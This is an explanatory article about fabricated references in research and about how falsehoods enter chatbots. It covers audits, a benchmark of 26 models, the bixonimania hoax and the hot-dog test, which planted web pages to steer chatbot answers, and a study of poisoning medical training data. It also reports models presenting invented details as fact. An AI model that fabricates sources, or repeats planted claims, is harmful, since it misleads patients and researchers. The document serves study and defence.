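In one case, the cited paper may have been written after the reference to it. Bienz and colleagues could not find the work at the location given in the reference, but an unfinished paper with exactly that title was on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload papers. It had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Somebody had uploaded it on the deadline day for the paper that cited it. Someone later uploaded 40 similar papers from the same account. The researchers do not say who was behind it, but the upload would have satisfied a reviewer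 who only searched for the title.

### The Columbia audit

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in medicine at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew chatbots fabricate references, so he checked his own. The journal's editor still found a fake one that the chatbot had added, as Topaz recounts in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He and his colleagues then audited about 2.5 million articles from the freely reusable part of PubMed Central, and *The Lancet* published their results in May 2026.

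Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an analysis that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 during 2025 and one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. The share of papers affected therefore rose about tenfold, while the often-quoted twelvefold rise refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

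Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many fabricated references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone as the Columbia team found in three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the Columbia program's reliance on identifiers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that the program used each reference's identifier to fetch the matching record, then compared the two. The program skipped more than a fifth of the references. These may well include a large share of the fabrications, because a nonexistent work usually has no valid identifier.

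The Columbia count is therefore best treated as a minimum. Zhao's estimate is probably nearer the true total, but it does not identify which references are fake. The Columbia count does, and validation confirmed about 91% of those it flagged. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, called the findings serious but said the letter gave too little detail about its AI-assisted method.

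Both teams found that the sharpest increase began in mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. The Columbia team points out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, but this can't explain the same delay on arXiv, which has no such wait. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with newer tools that automatically search for sources and assemble reference lists.

AI may not be the only cause. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in 2025, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. The Columbia team thinks this pattern is consistent with paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. The team also found 57% more fabricated references per paper in review articles, which summarise earlier research, than in other papers. Reviews have longer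 reference lists, so each of their references may be no more likely to be fabricated.

When the team finished its audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. They had acted on about 45. Some of the papers they hadn't acted on were only weeks old, and their publishers may not have known about the problem.

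Editors and researchers disagree about what publishers should do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting every affected paper, partly because this would frighten authors into checking their references. Topaz prefers a correction if the fabricated references are minor, and a retraction if they are central to the paper's conclusions, as they might be in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fake. In the Columbia count, 2,564 papers had one or two fabricated references and 246 had more, so retracting them all could remove many sound results from the literature. But an author who cites a nonexistent source never opened it, which is a good reason to doubt the author's account of the other sources.

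Topaz says some fabricated references already appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use when they write treatment guidelines. Columbia's account gives no example, and no known case connects a fabricated reference to a patient's treatment.

### Audits of conferences and large publishers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers often have only a few weeks. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences and found at least one nonexistent reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences, and their results appear below with those of Bienz's team and the Columbia team.

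| Publications | Earlier share of papers affected | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical journals | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Language-processing conferences | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| AI and security conferences | 0.89% (average for 2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| High-performance computing conferences | None found (2021) | 3.7% (2025) |

All four rates rose, but they are not a sound basis for ranking the fields because the studies counted different things. Sakai's team checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the main language-processing conferences. Xu's team counted real works with seriously wrong titles as well as works that nobody could find, which helps explain why its rate was already close to 1% before chatbots. That earlier rate is more than half of the team's 2025 rate, so not every untraceable reference can be blamed on AI.

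In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) applied a stricter test to research on computing education. They counted a reference only if repeated searches failed to find it and it contained clearly false details. They found 30 such references across all the conferences and journals they studied. Thirteen were completely invented, and the other 17 attached at least some invented authors to a real title. At the field's main symposium, the number of references that met the test rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

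Outside computing, *Nature*'s reporters worked with the company Grounded AI to examine a random sample of about 4,000 publications released in 2025 by five large publishers. Grounded AI's software ranked the publications by how suspicious they looked, and the reporters checked the top 100 by hand. At least 65 cited something that did not seem to exist, 22 cited only real works and 13 were unclear. If the rate in the full sample held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. This estimate counts publications across all of scholarship, whereas Zhao's similar figure of 146,932 counts references in four archives.

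Authors seldom admit that a chatbot supplied a reference. The four high-performance computing conferences all required authors to disclose AI use, but nobody disclosed using it for references. In one paper, a link to a real source ended in a tag that ChatGPT adds, although the authors had declared using AI only for grammar. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because an author may have taken a fabricated reference from a database in good faith.

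### Asking 26 models for a missing reference

Audits of published papers cannot show how often models fabricate references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues tested this directly in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026). They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers, asked the models to supply it, and then searched four databases for every title the models returned.

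Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that did not exist. Among the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, fabricated works in 98.4% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate at 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of requests, and 21.3% of the answers it gave were fabricated. Declining is often the right response, but only one other model declined more than 3% of requests.

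A model that names a real paper can still describe it wrongly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of responses. But every detail was correct in 55% of all responses from Opus and only 20% from Sonnet. The models usually got the journal, year and first author right but made up the coauthors.

The test was harder than ordinary use because the models had no web search, which most assistants now have, and because 50 of the 69 passages were published with a fabricated reference, and some may have no real paper that fits. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce an entirely fabricated reference and failed every time, though the model still got authors and identifiers wrong. They expect complete fabrications to disappear as models improve. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from web search across 13 models from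 2024 and 2025, but they accessed the models through an outside service that may not have used the full search tools.

In their test, about 28% of the references dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Recent papers, like obscure people's birthdays, seldom appear in the training data.

A small amount of unchecked AI output could explain the rates of nonexistent references in published papers. If a model fabricates 35% of its references, arXiv papers would reach a rate of 0.39% if about one reference in 90 came straight from the model and all the others were real.

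Models also rarely invent the same reference twice. When Topaz and colleagues gave models published passages that had cited a fabricated reference, the models usually made up a different one. So if several papers cite the same nonexistent work, their authors most likely copied it from one another or from a database.

### Official reports

Governments and their advisers have published nonexistent references too. Zhao and colleagues mention a prominent American government report on children's health, whose fake citations officials played down. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases of AI-generated text or citations entering official or semi-official documents, including in South Africa. A World Bank paper on obesity had at least 14 fake references, according to Retraction Watch. The consultancy KPMG published a report on AI that contained AI fabrications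 (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*).

A fabricated reference can be harder to detect in an official report than in a research paper. A journalist who repeats one of the report's findings will probably attribute it to the government department and leave out the study cited in the footnote. Without the title, readers can't search for the study and find that it doesn't exist, and the claim has gained the department's authority. This would be citation laundering even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

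Zhao and colleagues think fabrications are probably more common in government reports, court filings and journalism than in science, because those fields have no comparable catalogue for checking claims. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. When a government report cites academic studies, the usual databases work just as well for checking those references, and its writers could run the whole list through a reference checker before publication.

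### Reference checkers

A reference checker splits each reference into title, authors, year and identifier, searches several databases and compares the results with the reference. Xu's program accepts a title if it is at least 90% the same as one in a database, which allows for a typing error or a small difference in wording. It sends the rest to a person to check.

Several tools for detecting fabricated references are already in use. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all its own journals with Grounded AI's checker. The company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, and flagged 9,000 for people to inspect. About 1,000 manuscripts had at least one flagged reference. The organisers rejected the manuscripts with confirmed fabrications but would not say how many. Authors can check their references with a free tool, CheckIfExist, before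 they submit.

False alarms are common because real references far outnumber fake ones. Suppose 0.39% of references are fabricated and a checker catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. In 10,000 references, it would flag 39 fabrications and about 100 real works, so only 28% of its warnings would be correct. Similarly, a program used by Xu and colleagues flagged 2,530 references, of which 739, or 29%, turned out to be invalid. Sixteen assistants took about a month to sort the flagged references.

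The burden is much smaller for a single author. The same hypothetical checker would raise a false alarm about once in every two or three papers, and the author could settle it in a minute by opening the source. So it makes sense for authors to check their references before they submit, although editors would still need to screen the papers of those who don't.

Sakai and colleagues found that the more references their program flagged in a paper, the more likely the paper was to contain a fabricated one. Only about 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained a fabrication, compared with 61% of papers with four. Many false alarms come from errors in the databases. Denny and colleagues found a database record that gave the surname Chesñevar as "Ches nevar", although the printed paper had it right.

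Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is an unreliable check. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models judged only 38% correctly on average, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

People named in fabricated references can also catch them. Google Scholar alerted the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, which resembled one of his preprints but placed it in *Nature*. A coauthor of the dental paper said the reference came from a ChatGPT suggestion, and the journal corrected it in March 2026. Most people who are falsely cited probably never find out. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* took the unusual step of writing to people who had been falsely cited, including the Harvard historian Sarah Richardson, according to Retraction Watch's *Above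 and beyond* (2026).

### Real papers that do not support the claim

A reference checker confirms that a work exists, but not that it contains what the citing author says it does. It would pass a real paper that was on the wrong subject or reached the opposite conclusion. It would also pass a fake study that somebody had posted online. An article in the medical journal *Cureus*, since retracted, cited one such study about an invented disease.

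This kind of error is older than chatbots and probably more common than complete fabrication. Earlier reviews cited by the Columbia team found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, though that figure includes minor slips. In Wiki Education's review of Wikipedia articles, real sources that did not support the text were far more common than invented ones, but nobody has made a comparable count for AI-assisted research papers. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, calls nonexistent references the "tip of the iceberg" and thinks inaccurate or biased citations of real work are the bigger problem.

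Specialists may disagree about whether a paper supports a claim, and several papers could support the same claim. In their test of 26 models, Topaz and colleagues did not check whether cited papers supported the claims, and Zhao and colleagues say that reliable automatic methods for doing so are still under development.

Existence checks could make the remaining errors harder to find. An author whose reference fails the check may keep asking the chatbot for replacements until one passes. The paper would then cite a real work that the author has never read, in support of a sentence written before anyone had found a source for it. An editor who ran the checker again would see no warning.

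## Bixonimania, a disease invented to test chatbots

In November 2024 three Indian dermatologists cited an online preprint about bixonimania, a disease that did not exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had invented it with her team that spring to test whether chatbots would repeat it.

Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* on 7 April 2026, under the headline "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real". The experiment tests how a falsehood already on the web gets into and out of chatbots' answers. It cannot measure how often language models fabricate, because people made up bixonimania.

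### Planting the disease

Osmanovic Thunström teaches medicine and psychology students, and had noticed that few of them knew where language models get their information. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted an example they could follow from a passing mention on the web to a chatbot's answer. Much training data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2007, so she put the word "bixonimania" where its software would find it. She also invented a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to give extra weight to both.

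| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania, on the website Medium |
| During April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint appears on Preprints.org |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint appears there |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes a paper citing the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
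| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

The team filled both preprints with clues that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), claims that software could detect the disease with 92% accuracy, and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS *Enterprise*, and says its funding came from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, for its work in "advanced trickery". Preprints.org approved the preprint ten days after the team submitted it.

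Other signs took some specialist knowledge to spot. Both preprints give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red light. In the second, *Bixonimania* (2024), people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z" react most strongly, but the Fitzpatrick scale has only six types, numbered I to VI. Three of the preprint's nine references have bixonimania in their titles. Two of those are dated 2023, the year before the team started writing about the disease, so looking them up would have exposed the hoax.

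Later accounts have mixed up the two preprints. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the sentence about the paper being made up appeared next to one about 50 made-up participants. The sentence about the paper is in the results of the first preprint, while the one about the participants is in the second. SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe, writes that the first paragraph denied the disease existed, but both preprints open by describing it as real.

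These details affect how much blame readers deserve. The dermatologists cited the second preprint, which mentions "made-up individuals" several times but never states that the whole paper is invented. Apart from the impossible skin types, its abstract looks serious. A person or program that read only the abstracts would have missed nearly all the jokes.

### What the April replies show

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the condition. According to Smithsonian magazine, summarising *Nature*, some of these replies were to direct questions about bixonimania and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

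The dates suggest that the chatbots' first answers about the disease came from web retrieval. The second preprint did not exist in April. Any April reply that used the first preprint came within five days of its appearance, and earlier replies could only have used the blog posts. Developers normally collect training data months before they release a model, so the chatbots available that April could hardly have learned the word in training. Copilot was also part of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Osmanovic Thunström had designed the test with training data in mind, and later answers may have come from that data.

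Asking a chatbot to define bixonimania is a weak test of whether it has found a page about the disease, because the question implies that the disease exists and the model may accept that premise without having found one. When Suzgun and colleagues put invented details into questions about the news, chatbots accepted them in the same way.

The questions about symptoms are better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce the word "bixonimania" by chance. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. So a worried user could have received the false diagnosis, but most people with sore eyes would probably have been given other explanations first.

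Quoted replies also don't show how often a chatbot got the answer wrong. A useful control would be a second invented disease that the researchers publish nothing about. Suppose a chatbot accepted the planted disease as real in 60 of 100 conversations and the unpublished one in 40. The planted pages would account for only about 20 of the 60 failures, and the model's tendency to agree with the user would explain the rest.

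### The paper in *Cureus*

*Cureus* is a peer-reviewed medical journal owned by Springer Nature, which also publishes *Nature*. For *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in Haryana, India. Patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones.

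In discussing that result, the paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" (POM means dark circles) and adds that research on the mechanism is under way. The preprint suited the paper's argument because it offered a reason why screens might darken the skin. But bixonimania supposedly turns the eyelids pink, and most of the patients had brown pigmentation. The preprint's abstract also mentions skin types Q and Z, which should have alerted any dermatologist who read it.

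How the reference reached the paper is uncertain. Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check that the dermatologists "probably asked AI" for rare conditions to include, received a credible reference and did not read it. If she is right, the disease went from a preprint to a chatbot and then into a journal. But this is her inference, and the dermatologists could also have found the preprint through an ordinary search, since its title contains both "blue light" and "periorbital hyperpigmentation". In either case, they could have copied the reference without reading the preprint.

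She also believes that the *Cureus* paper made chatbots' answers more confident, because a peer-reviewed journal now used the name. This is plausible, and would be accidental citation laundering. However, chatbots had presented the disease as real seven months before the paper appeared, so they could repeat it without a journal's support.

The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The editors no longer had confidence in the paper's "accuracy or provenance". The authors disagree with the retraction. The notice does not mention AI or identify the other two references. One may be a review of the concept of stress, which Banchhor and colleagues cite for a darkening of the eyelids in thyroid disease, though a numbering error could also explain that citation.

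The paper mentions bixonimania in one sentence of its discussion, and none of its 250 patients had been diagnosed with it. Nothing in the retraction notice suggests that the patients were invented. Under the approach Topaz favours for fabricated references, a correction might have been enough, because the paper's main findings did not depend on the disease. *Cureus* retracted it instead, which was reasonable because three of the paper's 13 references were doubtful.

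*Cureus* retracted the paper 16 months after publishing it and eight days before *Nature* published its report. Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* three days after the report, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The timing suggests that press attention, rather than routine checks by either publisher, led to both decisions.

### Whether it was right to plant it

Osmanovic Thunström says she consulted doctors and patients beforehand and tried to make the experiment as harmless as possible. She chose a mild complaint with a cheap remedy. The first preprint claims most patients recover after wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. She argues that others could use the method maliciously. For example, a company selling an eye treatment could just as easily post two blogs and two preprints, without the jokes her team included.

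But the first preprint also makes a false claim about a real illness, that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis. Someone with an eye infection might believe this, buy the glasses and wait two weeks before seeing a doctor. Nobody is known to have come to harm, but anyone who had would be hard to trace, because the researchers could not know who had asked a chatbot about sore eyes. Those users also had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

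The jokes were the main safeguard against people believing the disease was real, but they worked only for those who opened the preprints. Chatbot answers left out the references to Sideshow Bob and the Starfleet Academy, so people who learned of the disease from a chatbot didn't see these clues.

A similar test on a subject unrelated to health could do less damage. Researchers who need a medical example could set a date for withdrawing their pages, create an automatic alert for the invented word, and write to any journal that prints it. An early warning might have let the dermatologists remove one sentence before *Cureus* retracted the whole paper.

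### A hot dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain ran a test with much lower stakes. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. It cited an imaginary South Dakota championship and listed both invented competitors and real colleagues who had given permission. Within a day Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated his claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

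A one-day interval effectively rules out training, so this is cleaner evidence of retrieval than the bixonimania replies. The case also helps explain why so little text was enough. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, which makes the subject easy to dominate. Germain's page had no competition, and neither did the material on bixonimania, a word nobody else used. A single blog post claiming that conjunctivitis comes from blue light would have had to compete with thousands of sound medical pages.

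The assistants presented Germain's boast as a fact. They could have avoided this error, without knowing anything about hot dogs, by saying that Germain ranks himself first on his personal website. That answer would have been true, and it would have let readers judge how much the ranking was worth.

The OECD's database of AI incidents lists Germain's test as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), with a summary labeled "AI generated".

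### Asking before and after a fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested whether chatbots' answers change after it publishes a correction. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini a neutrally worded question about a circulating claim just before publishing their own article on it, then asked again once the article was online.

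Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from afterwards, and some entries cover several models. The list does not give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. Most of the errors concerned images and videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight, which ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated as real.

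All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly after the fact-check appeared, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election celebration. In several other cases, Grok or a Gemini model cited Full Fact's article in its new answer. Those citations are good evidence that the fact-check caused the change, which might otherwise have come from asking a second time or from another outlet's article.

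Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro also kept describing a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, although Grok and another Gemini model had used the fact-check to identify it as fake. Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. It also withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

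OpenAI objected that Full Fact had reached the models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, and so had not tested ChatGPT as most people use it. It also objected that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection partly excuses the answers, because a model that cannot open a link may have only the wording of the question to go on. But when Full Fact asked about a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT's answer was that the video matched footage an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024, and it named a street in Tel Aviv. If the model could not open the video, it had no basis for those details and could have responded that it was unable to check.

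Google made a similar complaint about the developer channel and added that some of the Gemini models were out of date. When it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the answers consistently debunked them. The consumer version may well be more accurate, but Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks were already online, so the result doesn't show how that version would have answered on the first day, before any correction was published.

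### How a correction travels

Because an assistant with web search looks up pages for each answer, a correction can reach users as quickly as the original error did. After *Nature*'s report, several chatbots began answering questions about bixonimania correctly. A Wikipedia article now describes it as a hoax.

Having so few other pages about bixonimania helped the hoax at first and now helps the correction. When only two blogs and two preprints use a word, a handful of news stories can outnumber them within days, and a search for the word will find those stories because they repeat it. Today's correct answers are therefore a poor test of whether chatbots have become more sceptical, since a chatbot that finds *Nature*'s report can answer correctly by repeating it. Testing whether the same chatbot would recognise another invented disease would require asking about one that no journalist has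 exposed.

Retrieval can spread a correction quickly, but only after someone has written it. The first preprint appeared 711 days before *Nature*'s report. Even if a chatbot took a day to pick up the news, nearly all the delay was the time people took to expose the hoax publicly. Full Fact's corrections could work faster because its reporters were already investigating the claims when they asked the first question.

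The correction also helps only if the user's question leads to it. A search for "bixonimania" will probably turn up the exposure, but a question about dark circles and screens may turn up the *Cureus* paper instead. The retraction notice may not appear in a search for the disease's name, because it refers only to "a fictitious disease". An assistant that retrieved the sentence from the original paper without checking whether it had been retracted could still present it as a finding from a medical journal.

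Even a quick correction changes only later answers. Someone who asked ChatGPT about pink eyelids in 2024 will not get a new answer unless they ask again.

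## From published text back into training data

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 scientific papers, and several language models had learned to produce it. The case is unusually good evidence that models can learn a published mistake in training, although AI did not create this one.

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper about wastewater and posted a comment on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research, in November 2022. He also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers. Magazinov found more examples, mostly in papers with authors from Iran, and suspected a scanning error, according to Retraction Watch (2025). In a two-column article from 1959, the word "vegetative" is in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy"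 in the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found this fault in the scans of two papers from the 1950s. They also support a second explanation, suggested by some Retraction Watch readers, that the phrase is a mistranslation of the name of a real technique, scanning electron microscopy. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers used the nonsense phrase in their English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, before chatbots were widely available.

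The publisher MDPI later corrected the phrase in one paper to "scanning electron microscopy", which fits the Farsi explanation. Elsevier at first defended another paper's use of the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but eventually issued a correction too. The material in that paper was cellulose made by bacteria.

### Dating the error

Developers seldom publish their training data, so Snoswell and colleagues instead gave the models passages from the 1950s papers and looked at how each model continued them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still produced it. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations were all the nonsense phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely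 as the next alternative.

These results suggest that the phrase entered OpenAI's training data between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The researchers then compared what was known about each model's data and identified Common Crawl, the archive of copied web pages, as the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that they could identify it only because OpenAI had disclosed using Common Crawl for GPT-3.

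The dating is uncertain. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, and larger models retain more of their training data, so GPT-2 might have been trained on the phrase without learning it. OpenAI's copy of Common Crawl also covered 2016 to 2019, so it could have included the bad scans, the early Iranian papers or both.

Freethink writes that the team "seemingly" proved Magazinov's theory that models learned the phrase and researchers then copied it from them into new papers. The test supports only the claim that models learned the phrase. GPT-3 cannot explain the papers from 2017 and 2019, and the phrase may have entered the later ones through translation software or copying from earlier papers. The method also works only for errors that somebody has already noticed.

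### How text becomes training data

A web page has to pass through several stages before a model learns from it. First, a program called a crawler follows links and copies the pages it finds. Common Crawl offers more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes) of such copies for free. But Baack (2024) reports in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* that Common Crawl's main crawl engineer called its share of the web "very, very small".

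Some sites, such as Scott Shambaugh's blog, also block crawlers. A crawler that obeyed his block could copy an article that misquotes him but not the blog post that would expose the error.

Developers then filter the copies. For GPT-3, OpenAI scored pages from Common Crawl by how closely they resembled collections it considered high quality and discarded most of the low-scoring ones, according to its 2020 paper on the model. A filter like this removes spam and garbled text, but it measures how a page reads, not whether it is true. It would probably keep a well-edited newspaper article that contains an invented quotation, and it might discard an accurate but badly written local blog.

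Developers also remove duplicates. If a hundred newspapers print the same agency story, a program can detect the matching text and keep one copy. This limits how many times a syndicated error appears in the training data, but a rewritten version of the story may survive because its wording differs.

Finally, developers decide how often to use each source in training. GPT-3's training went through the Wikipedia collection about 3.4 times but covered only 44% of the filtered Common Crawl text, so an average Wikipedia sentence was used nearly eight times as often as one from Common Crawl. Newer models have different mixtures, which their developers usually keep secret.

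A false claim in a newspaper or encyclopedia may therefore affect a model more than one on an obscure site. It is more likely to pass the filter, the developer may show it to the model more often, and other writers are more likely to repeat it in their own words. These reasons suggest a difference but not its size. Measuring that would require an experiment that plants the same false claim in both kinds of source.

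### How often a model must meet a fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how models learn invented facts. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon. They then resumed training OLMo, a model whose developers publish its data and intermediate versions, and mixed the passages into the ordinary text. They showed the model some passages once and others ten times, with the repeats either identical or paraphrased.

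To measure learning, the researchers checked the probability the model gave to the right words at the end of a test sentence. The probability rose immediately after each reading, then declined as training continued on other text. Identical copies produced a larger rise than reworded ones, but the gain faded faster, so after 2,000 training steps the two had about the same effect. A model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, gained more from each reading than one with a billion.

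Even when a fact becomes more probable, the model may not state it. Suppose the model gives an invented name a probability of one in 100,000, and reading it ten times raises that a hundredfold, to one in 1,000. The model will still almost always write something else.

This fading helps explain why models know little about obscure subjects. If a fact appears rarely in the training data, the model may lose most of what it gained from one mention before it reaches the next. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tested OLMo on many real facts and found that the model's chance of recalling a fact rose with the logarithm of how often the fact appeared. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, so going from ten mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

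*LMEnt* (2025) concludes that frequency alone does not determine whether a model retains a fact, and that when the fact appears in training and which names are used for its subject may also matter. The study tracked which facts a model could answer questions about during training, and found that it kept learning some and forgetting others. The model learned the largest share of facts in the final stretch of training. No fixed number of mentions therefore guarantees that a model will learn a fabrication.

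The type of test matters too. Chang and colleagues found that training on a single passage most improved a model's recall of the original sentence. It improved the model's answers in different words less, and its ability to combine several facts least. Snoswell and colleagues tested the easiest of these, recall of the original wording, by giving models text from the 1950s papers. Their result shows that GPT-3 had absorbed the error, but a model could reproduce the garbled text and still never recommend vegetative electron microscopy to a student who asks how to examine a cell.

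Competition from true statements probably matters in training as it does in retrieval, and an invented disease such as bixonimania faces none.

### Small shares of medical falsehood

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of deliberately putting false medical claims into training data. They replaced 0.001% of the data with misinformation. Harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them increased by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The model's scores on standard tests did not change, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed.

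In a training set of 100 billion words, that 0.001% is a million words, enough for 2,000 articles of 500 words each. If all those articles promote the same few falsehoods, the model is trained on them many times. One invented quotation in one newspaper would make up a far smaller share, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn it.

Accidental fabrications also tend to differ from one another, as the models' invented references did. If a thousand different false references each appeared once in the training data, a model would probably not retain most of them. It would be much more likely to learn a single false reference that a thousand authors had copied. Circular reporting could therefore unintentionally have the same effect as the attack in the medical experiment.

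Using reputable sources only partly protects training data from fabricated facts. Alber and colleagues found that most medical terms in The Pile, the public collection of training text used in the experiment, came from PubMed Central and abstracts of medical papers. PubMed Central now contains thousands of papers that cite nonexistent sources. The names of particular medicines were among the rarest terms, so the data would probably contain little accurate text to offset a false claim about an uncommon drug.

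The researchers also built a program that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of its warnings were correct. This kind of check can stop a falsehood that the model has already learned, but only on subjects the database covers.

### Model collapse

The best-known research on AI text in training data concerns a different problem, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, they studied a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Early in the process, the models lose rare material. Later, their output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original text.

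A simple calculation shows why rare material goes first. Suppose that one sentence in a million in the original text mentions a certain disease. A model learns this rate perfectly and writes a million sentences, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

so there is a 37% chance that the disease disappears in a single generation. If it does, no later model can learn about it, because each one sees only its predecessor's output.

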